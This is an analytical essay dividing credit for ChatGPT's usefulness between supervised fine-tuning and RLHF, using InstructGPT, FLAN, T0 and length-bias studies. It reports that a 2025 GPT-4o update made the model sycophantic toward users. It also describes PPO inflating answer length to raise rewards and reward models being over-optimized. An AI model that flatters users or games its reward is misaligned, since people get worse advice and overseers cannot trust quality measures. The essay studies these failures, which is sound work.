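Most comparisons between supervised and preference-trained models measure blind preference and report a win rate. Win rates are awkward for dividing up credit because they don't add. If people prefer B to A 80% of the time and C to B 80% of the time, the two figures can't simply be summed to compare C with A. Elo points do add. Turning the Elo formula around gives the lead $d$ that corresponds to a win rate $p$:

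$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the InstructGPT paper, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. These win rates correspond to leads of about 301 and 156 Elo points. Given the margins of error, the first lead could be anywhere from 263 to 346 points and the second from 123 to 191.

The conversion assumes that each model has a single strength and that only the difference between two models' strengths affects which one wins. The reward model's loss is based on the same assumption. The assumption fails if one model is better at poems and the other at code, because the win rate then depends on how many poems the testers asked for. We can add points from different tests only if the judges and prompts are comparable.

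We can check how well the points add up using Ouyang and colleagues' data. They compared both InstructGPT and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's academic tasks with the same baseline model. From those two results, the formula predicts that labelers would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model about 87% of the time. In a direct comparison, labelers preferred it 78% of the time, a lead about 100 points smaller than predicted. An error of that size could be larger than the effect of a whole training stage.

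A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is. A letter that wins because the other one invents a law counts the same as a letter that wins because its closing line is nicer. If a model were very slightly better on every prompt and the judges always noticed, it would win 100% of the time, and the formula would give it an infinite lead.

### Dividing the points between two stages

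Even perfect measurements would not give each stage a fixed share. Here are some invented scores for four versions of a model:

| Version | Elo points above the base model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 200 |
| Preference training alone | 150 |
| Both | 270 |

If preference training comes last, it adds 70 points, or 26% of the total. If it comes first, it adds 150, or 56%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's solution to this kind of problem is to average what an ingredient adds over every possible order:

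$$\text{preference training's share} = \frac{(270-200) + (150-0)}{2} = 110$$

By the same method, supervised fine-tuning gets 160 points, and the two shares add up to 270.

The order matters here because instruction tuning and RLHF partly do the same job. Either one can teach a base model to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions, so whichever comes second has less left to teach. Their separate gains add up to 350 points, but using both gains only 270, an overlap of 80. A better base model and fine-tuning, by contrast, can each make the other more valuable.

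The Shapley average splits the credit fairly, but it doesn't correspond to any choice OpenAI had to make. OpenAI already had a supervised model and had to decide whether to train it further, so in this example the relevant figure would be the 70 points that RLHF added to that model. Had it skipped supervised fine-tuning instead, it would have lost 120 points. Those losses add up to 190 points, not the total improvement of 270, because either stage could have supplied the other 80 by itself. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement even if one says RLHF contributed a quarter of the improvement and the other says it contributed more than half.

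The shares also depend on the unit. The scores in the table become 50%, 76%, 70% and 83% when converted to win rates against the base model. Preference training's share is then 20% if it comes last and 62% if it comes first. Including the base model and the chat format would make four ingredients, which can go in 24 orders. A full calculation would need scores for 16 versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI released only one.

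### Judges like long answers

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a win rate can depend on the length of answers. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 instructions. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer these instructions normally, then asked it to be concise, and then asked for as much detail as possible. Against its own normal answers, the model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

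One sentence in the prompt changed the same model's Elo rating by 313 points, more than InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. The judges were different, so this doesn't mean that length explains InstructGPT's lead. Some of the preference for detail is also reasonable, since a short answer may leave out a step the reader needs.

Researchers can correct for length by adding it to the formula for who wins:

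$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which researchers estimate from many comparisons. Setting $z$ to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Dubois and colleagues used a version of this formula that also accounted for the difficulty of each instruction. With the correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the corrected ranking were open models trained with RLHF.

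Human voters also favor longer answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same kind of correction to these votes, for length and for the use of lists, headers and bold text. The coefficient for length was 0.249, about eight times the one for lists (0.031), and those for headers and bold text were even smaller. After the correction, xAI's small model Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

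This correction can also go too far. A step-by-step answer is longer and more likely to be right, and the formula may attribute its success to length. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to the emotional tone of answers and acknowledged a similar problem, since positive answers may also be better.

Preference training is hard to measure partly because it makes answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. On a set of general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and its reward score rose. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of that rise remained, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

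They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length. For the general questions it was 156 tokens, so any answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and any answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5. The model trained on this formula beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal PPO. In conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

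PPO probably did more than teach the model to please judges that like long answers, though the suspicion is reasonable because the judges were OpenAI models standing in for people. Singhal and colleagues also took eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. These were longer than the answers from the model trained on the length formula, yet they won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% in conversations. The team suspected that the penalty for drifting from the supervised model had kept PPO from padding its answers and pushed it to be more descriptive instead. People might therefore be right to prefer the PPO model, but these results suggest that little of its improvement came from the human judgments in the reward model.

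OpenAI's reward model may have learned more than these did. Still, a preference-trained model's raw win rate probably overstates what the training added. Text-davinci-003, for example, wrote longer answers than text-davinci-002.

### Labelers are not users

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they might misread what users wanted. For example, a contractor who reads a tenant's request for a letter about a boiler can't tell whether the tenant hopes to stay on good terms with the landlord or is preparing to sue. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' tastes. But they came from the same vendors and had not written the prompts either.

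A win rate also depends on what the judges are told to value. OpenAI asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when it collected the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Measured usefulness also depends on the choice of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from people trying out models in OpenAI's Playground. Labelers classed 45.6% of these prompts as requests to generate text and 11.2% as brainstorming. Only 15% were question answering, and 8.4% were chat.

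ChatGPT's users ask for somewhat different things. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a large sample of conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and programming was a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's summary of the same study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts 49% of messages under "asking" for information or advice, 40% under "doing" a task such as drafting text, and 11% under "expressing". Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* notes that people who want help with writing mostly ask for changes to text they already have.

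The mismatch in prompts may matter less than it seems. In an invented example, a preference-trained model beats a supervised one 75% of the time on writing and brainstorming and 55% of the time on everything else. It would win 66% overall on InstructGPT's mix of prompts, about 57% of which were writing and brainstorming, and 63% if that share were 40%. The mix would matter much more if preference training made some kinds of answer worse, for instance by making false statements more persuasive.

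According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three topics still lead, though images and other media have reached 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. These figures probably understate business and technical use, since OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex. The data runs from July 2024 to September 2026, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT's first weeks, when people were still finding out what it could do.

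The usage study also offers a rough measure of satisfaction. Solveo reports that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one when people were expressing themselves, but by only 2.7 to one when they wanted technical help. People can easily tell that a program has failed when it crashes, but someone who wants sympathy may be happy with almost any reply that is kind.

### An update that users liked too much

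In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April,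 and by Sunday the company had decided to reverse it.

The update had done better on benchmarks, in blind preference tests and on continued use, but none of these measured whether its advice was good. For example, someone who liked ChatGPT's answer about the cafe and then opened the cafe would probably have lost money.

The preferences used to train the original ChatGPT may have been less misleading. In 2022, OpenAI relied on paid trainers who ranked several answers side by side, and they had less reason to reward flattery than users reading replies about their own ideas. But paid trainers can also mistake a pleasant answer for a correct one, so a high win rate needs to be backed by tests of whether the answers are true or the code runs.

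Averages can also hide disagreement. A win rate of 60% could mean that everyone slightly prefers the new model, or that most people love it and the rest strongly dislike it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

Rare disasters are even easier to miss. Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers record problems such as violent content and harmful advice, but most of these were too rare to show a significant difference between models. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. That would be about 560,000 people, though ChatGPT need not have caused their symptoms. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain none of them with a probability of

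$$(1 - 0.0007)^{1000} \approx 0.50$$

Some problems are rare overall but common in certain conversations. An Anthropic study quoted by the programmer Simon Willison looked at conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behavior in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two topics as exceptions. A test made up mostly of cover letters and recipes would barely detect this sycophancy.

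GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder. In October 2025, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

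## What the InstructGPT experiment shows

OpenAI published something close to an ablation for InstructGPT, though it did not publish one for ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took requests from real customers and asked people to compare the answers GPT-3 gave before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after PPO.

The InstructGPT experiment's best-known result is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the InstructGPT model had both SFT and PPO while GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, and we can't tell from this result which of the two methods made the difference.

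### The contractors and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time and whose replies scored about 6 out of 7 on average. Among the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

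Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in OpenAI's Playground. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. It also split the data by customer, so the test set had no prompts from customers whose prompts were used in training.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What contractors supplied |
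|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied only 11% of the SFT prompts, compared with 80% of the reward model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. Contractors had to write the first prompts because customers rarely gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Many of these prompts were variations on one another. A contractor would write an instruction with several worked examples, and the team would sample different examples to make several training prompts from it.

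### Five versions of GPT-3

The team worked with three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- GPT-3 without any fine-tuning
- GPT-3 with a crafted prompt, meaning some fixed text with examples placed before each request
- the SFT model
- the PPO model
- PPO-ptx, the version with pretraining text mixed in, which is the one called InstructGPT below

Two of the researchers competed to write the crafted prompt. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts. The team chose the one that got GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

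To put all the models on one scale, labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 did worst. The crafted prompt improved it, SFT did better than the prompt, and PPO did better than SFT.

The crafted prompt cut the largest InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85% to 71%, or from a lead of 301 Elo points to 156. Two people working for an hour each closed nearly half of the Elo gap without any further training of GPT-3. This supports the view that much of InstructGPT's advantage came from abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI similarly described the training in its announcement as a way to "unlock" abilities that were hard to reach through prompts.

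The same contractors trained and judged the models, but their individual tastes explain little of the result. The team confirmed it with new contractors. They also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings they had learned from.

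The test prompts were a more serious concern because customers had written them for an early InstructGPT, so they suited models that follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, such as the start of a list or the opening of a story. The results were much the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

### What PPO added to supervised fine-tuning

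InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons with what Ouyang and colleagues call "our baseline". They name the 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline for these tests. This win rate is the most useful number in the paper for dividing credit between SFT and preference training. For the two smaller sizes, they chart the gap without giving the values.

InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons, well above the roughly 55% we would expect if demonstrations were nearly as good as RLHF. That win rate is equivalent to a lead of 176 Elo points, out of a total lead of 301 over plain GPT-3. PPO would therefore account for 58% of the improvement when it is added last.

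However, adding Elo points was off by about 100 points when we checked it against the FLAN model. If the same error applies here, SFT by itself was worth about 225 points and PPO's share falls to 44%. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of PPO's share, but the other half is measured from GPT-3 without a helpful prompt.

The team's other comparisons put the SFT model clearly ahead of GPT-3 with the crafted prompt, but InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time and the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Taken alone, those two figures suggest that 13,000 demonstrations were no better than a good prompt. Labelers may have judged the pairs in different rounds or by slightly different standards, and the margins of error overlap, so we should not trust any precise split of the credit.

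### Was the supervised model a fair opponent?

As the table of prompts shows, the SFT model trained mostly on requests that contractors had made up, whereas PPO trained on 31,144 requests from customers. The final test also used customers' requests, so part of PPO's advantage may come from training on prompts more like those in the test. OpenAI could also have used PPO's prompts to collect demonstrations for SFT.

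*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports that someone at a talk asked Long Ouyang whether the training method explained why InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and handle some code. Ouyang was not sure, but suspected that the reason was the variety of uses customers had found for the models.

Contractors also put far more work into the comparisons than into the demonstrations. They ranked 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in total, and wrote fewer than 13,000. Reading an answer takes less time than writing one, but the rankings still added a lot of work. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the contractors had spent that time writing more demonstrations.

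The demonstrations contractors wrote were short. For prompts they made up themselves, the average answer was 38 tokens long, and half were 18 tokens or fewer. For customers' prompts, the average was 88 tokens. A model that learns from such answers will probably write short ones too, even when a customer asks for a story or an essay.

There is some evidence that this happened. In a separate test of toxic language, labelers rated how well three 175-billion-parameter models continued a piece of text. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but labelers liked them least, even less than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was writing very short or broken continuations. If it was also too brief in the main test, longer demonstrations might have fixed part of the problem without preference training. The paper reports no correction for length in its win rates.

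The team also helped the SFT model by using the reward model to decide which version to keep, so human rankings had already influenced the supposedly supervised baseline. Choosing among a few finished models is a much weaker use of rankings than training on them, but without it the SFT model might have lost by more. The same applies to the crafted prompt, which the team also chose using the reward model.

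PPO started from a different SFT model, which the team had trained for two passes instead of 16, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The 73.4% therefore compares two finished models, not one model before and after PPO. That is arguably the better comparison for our purpose, because a company without preference training would have released its best SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues also tried several starting points for PPO, and the choice did not seem to matter much.

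PPO also needed tuning. Labelers rated its answers poorly when there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and when the penalty's coefficient was 2, a hundred times the value the team chose. The 73.4% is therefore what a well-tuned PPO achieved, and a team new to the method might have gained less.

### Was RLHF worth more than a hundredfold increase in size?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". Their evidence is that labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is 135 times as large.

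But this comparison makes any kind of fine-tuning look better than it is. When the large GPT-3 continues a request with more requests, a labeler will prefer almost any sensible answer, even one from a small model with little knowledge. A modest number of demonstrations can largely remove this fault, while making GPT-3 larger does little to fix it.

We would need two other comparisons to know how much of the win belongs to preference training:

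| Comparison | What it would tell us |
|---|---|
| Small SFT model against large GPT-3 | If the small model wins, demonstrations alone can outweigh the difference in size |
| Small InstructGPT against large SFT model | If the small model wins, preference training can outweigh the difference in size even when both models follow instructions |

Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether the small InstructGPT beat the large SFT model, or whether the small SFT model beat the large GPT-3. Both results would have been easy to report, since they scored every model against the large SFT model. The small InstructGPT probably did not beat the large SFT model, because that would have made a stronger headline than its win over untuned GPT-3. Whether the small SFT model beat the large GPT-3 is harder to guess. If it did, the small InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 is as much a result about demonstrations as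 about RLHF.

The team trained all three sizes of InstructGPT with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was more than four times the size of the smallest InstructGPT. Customers would not have to run the reward model, so the smallest InstructGPT would still be cheap to use, but the team could not have trained it this way with small models alone.

The claim also holds only for people's preferences. On standard academic tests, the large models kept a clear advantage. The scores in the table come from prompts without worked examples. The first row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the others give standard measures of overlap with a reference answer or translation.

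| Test | GPT-3, 175B | SFT, 175B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

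The small InstructGPT scored far below the large GPT-3 on all of these tests. A customer might have preferred the small model for writing friendly product descriptions, but would have gotten better translations from the large one.

SFT alone lowered the large model's score on all four tests, most of all on DROP. Adding plain PPO lowered all four scores further, by more than 10 points on SQuAD and translation.

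Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express such gains in a common unit by estimating how much more computing a developer would need to use in pretraining to get the same improvement. For InstructGPT, their estimates were more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions and more than 130 times for some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others.

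The figure of 3,900 is hard to read as a direct measurement, because the largest and smallest models in the experiment differ by a factor of only about 135 in pretraining compute. OpenAI trained each on the same amount of text. A larger figure must depend on some adjustment or extrapolation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also count SFT and RLHF as one improvement, so their figure, like the headline, doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

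### An earlier study with a tuned opponent

OpenAI had already run a better version of the size comparison, on a narrower task. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their supervised models learned from summaries that people had written of their own posts. The team then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train the summarization models against it. Paul Christiano, who later argued that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, led the team.

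Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the original Reddit summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Both models had learned to write summaries, so the smaller one did not win just because the larger one failed to attempt the task. This is much stronger evidence for preference training than InstructGPT's headline result.

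The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the extra length explained about a third of the lead over supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the Reddit ones about 65% of the time. They also gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model.

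But the supervised models were trained on mediocre summaries written by Reddit users, only 23% of which got a 7. A model that imitates hurried summaries will write hurried ones, and its scores are little evidence of how it would do if trained on careful ones. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have required spending a similar amount of labelers' time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive and left for future work. The InstructGPT experiment used better demonstrations but still did not give both methods the same budget.

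The 2020 study also partly separated the effects of human feedback and reinforcement learning. The team compared PPO with keeping the highest-scoring of many summaries from the supervised model. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers found their summaries about equally good. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from the human comparisons.

This benefit had a limit. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of models more and more strongly against a reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. More PPO is therefore not always better, and developers need fresh human judgments to know when to stop.

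### The cost of each stage

Preference training took much less compute than pretraining but much more than SFT. For the largest models, SFT took 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and PPO-ptx took 1.6%. Mixing in pretraining text roughly doubled the training time, so plain PPO would have taken perhaps half as much compute, and labelers would have liked its outputs about equally well. Davidson and colleagues put the total for InstructGPT at 0.31% of pretraining compute, well below the 1.8% that OpenAI's own figures imply.

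None of these figures include people's time. Ouyang and colleagues say only that collecting the data cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. The comparisons for the summarization study took thousands of hours of labelers' work, and the researchers spent a great deal of their own time checking its quality.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures that spending more on fine-tuning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of task their customers had. Scale AI drew the same conclusion in Andresen's article, published twelve days before ChatGPT's release. The company had an interest in this advice, since it supplied some of the labelers. But the advice is sound even if demonstrations account for half the improvement, because both kinds of fine-tuning together took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

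It is less clear that the money had to go into PPO. Ouyang and colleagues suggested trying simpler methods on the same data, such as training the model to imitate some of the answers from the comparisons, but they did not report testing this. OpenAI did use a similar method, FeedME, for text-davinci-002, which it released two months after announcing InstructGPT.

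## Why FLAN and T0 did not produce an assistant

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, two other groups had already fine-tuned language models to follow instructions, using far more examples than OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations. Google published FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, published T0 a month later. Both groups made their examples by rewriting academic datasets as instructions, and their models did well on academic tests. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same data, the result was a worse assistant than the model it had trained on its own demonstrations.

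### Turning a dataset into instructions

Language researchers have built many datasets that each test one skill. Some test natural language inference, the skill of telling whether one sentence follows from another. Each record in these datasets has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is 0 if the hypothesis follows from the premise, 2 if it contradicts the premise, and 1 if it does neither.

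Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, give a template that turns such a record into a plain question: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" With an invented record, it works like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969. |
| Hypothesis | Someone has walked on the Moon. |
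| Label | 0 |
| Question for the model | If "Two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969" is true, is it also true that "Someone has walked on the Moon"? |
| Answer to learn | Yes |

A label of 1 would make the answer "Maybe", and a label of 2 would make it "No". The model trains on the resulting text with the ordinary supervised loss, but the answer is only one word long.

BigScience collected templates from 36 contributors and encouraged them to vary the style. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Others reverse the task, for instance by giving an answer and asking for a plausible question.

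In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google did much the same with 62 datasets and ten templates for each. They started from the 137-billion-parameter base model behind LaMDA, Google's chatbot, and called their method "instruction tuning".

### Better scores on unfamiliar tasks

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, so they sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and tested each type on a model trained only on other types. For example, the FLAN model they tested on translation had not trained on any translation dataset.

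| Task | Base model, no examples in the prompt | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (overlap with a reference) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Writing a sentence from given words (overlap with a reference) | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive (% correct) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

In the first two rows, a few examples in the prompt helped the base model about as much as instruction tuning did. The base model could already translate, and the tuning mainly made it do so on request.

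With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The instructions themselves mattered, since FLAN averaged 55.2 on four types of task it had not been trained on, while a version trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions averaged 37.3. But tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which base models already do, and improved results on only three of seven such tests.

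T0 had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets it had not been trained on. It may also have been less sensitive to how a prompt was worded. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten wordings of one inference task, it scored near chance on nine of them.

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on unfamiliar tasks, but Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suspected that their different pretraining method and more varied prompts explained the difference.

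Many of these tests did not require the model to write anything, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to write a decent letter. For multiple-choice tasks, Sanh and colleagues compared the probabilities T0 gave to the possible answers and counted the most likely one as its choice.

### OpenAI trained GPT-3 on both datasets

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's. FLAN had 1.2 million examples, and T0 had 96 million, from which they sampled about a million. They used their reward model to pick the best version of each fine-tuned model. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations used to train OpenAI's SFT model.

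Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 given a well-chosen prompt, and below OpenAI's SFT model. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Training on a million academic examples thus improved responses to customers' requests about as much as adding a prompt written in an hour-long competition between two researchers.

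More of the same data would probably not have helped. The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

The test favored OpenAI's own models because its prompts came from the same source as many of their training prompts. A model trained on FLAN's data might have scored higher on a test of natural language inference. But the prompts in OpenAI's test came from real customers, so they are a better guide to what people wanted from an assistant.

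### Short answers to unusual questions

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for the result. First, academic researchers prefer tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, academic datasets don't contain a very wide variety of inputs, at least of the kinds real users would send.

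The mismatch extended beyond OpenAI's customers. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared a large collection of real requests to GPT models with academic benchmarks and found that people often asked for help with design and planning, which researchers had largely neglected.

Answers that are easy to score also tend to be short. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on many datasets and measured the length of the examples in each.

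 The table shows four of these datasets. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Average prompt (tokens) | Average answer (tokens) | Average turns | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2, FLAN's 2022 successor | 356 | 31 | 1.0 | 3.2% |
| Dolly, written by people | 118 | 91 | 1.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant, written by people | 35 | 213 | 1.6 | 58.1% |
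| ShareGPT, with answers from chatbots | 71 | 358 | 3.2 | 70.5% |

A typical Flan V2 example has a long passage and a short answer, while Open Assistant's examples tend to have short prompts and long answers. If a tenant asks whether a landlord can refuse to repair a boiler, a model trained on Flan V2 may well reply only "No", which could be correct but is not much help.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 favors long answers, which exaggerates the differences in the table, and OpenAI's SFT model beat the FLAN model even though OpenAI's demonstrations were also short. The kinds of request in the data probably mattered too.

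GPT-4's judgments also didn't always match people's. Wang and colleagues compared a 65-billion-parameter model, trained mostly on academic tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model whose data also included answers from OpenAI's models. Judged by GPT-4, the small model had a higher win rate (48.6%) than the large one (43.4%), but human annotators found the large model's answers acceptable more often.

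Flan V2 also contains almost no conversations, so a model trained on it gets little practice with follow-up questions. This matters more for ChatGPT than for the InstructGPT comparison, since only 8.4% of the customers' prompts were chat.

A model also can't learn much about tone from "Yes", or about careful hedging from "Maybe". BigScience left out datasets with potentially harmful content, so T0 had little chance to learn how to decline a harmful request. But refusals probably don't explain the SFT model's lead, because OpenAI was still exploring how to train models to refuse.

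The gap would have been more serious for a public chatbot. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to produce hateful text. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 82.6% of the time before fine-tuning, 61.4% after training on Flan V2 and 5.2% after training on Open Assistant. This is some evidence against Habryka's view that demonstrations could not control a chatbot well, though the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Open Assistant still did so 39.2% of the time.

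### Two meanings of "instruction tuning"

OpenAI trained its SFT, FLAN and T0 models from the same GPT-3 model without PPO, and used the reward model to choose the final version of each. The SFT model's lead over the other two therefore comes almost entirely from its training data.

It is harder to say how large that lead was. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model and the T0 model won 26.8%, which puts the SFT model ahead by about 149 and 175 Elo points. Its lead over the T0 model is almost the same as the 176 points that PPO added. But InstructGPT's direct leads over the FLAN and T0 models are about 220 and 230 points, and subtracting PPO's 176 points leaves the SFT model only 44 and 54 points ahead. These smaller figures fit better with Ouyang and colleagues' description of the two models as "slightly worse" than the SFT model.

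"Instruction tuning" can mean training on academic tasks rewritten as instructions, or training on examples of how an assistant should answer real requests. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* traces the modern method to both the academic work and the rise of prompting, and uses one name for all of it.

Training on assistant-style answers is the only serious alternative to RLHF as an explanation of ChatGPT's usefulness. FLAN's poor performance as an assistant doesn't prove that OpenAI needed RLHF, because OpenAI would never have released a chatbot trained only on FLAN. Its high benchmark scores are also weak evidence that supervised training was enough, since few people want a chatbot for natural language inference.

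### Flan-PaLM and the Flan Collection

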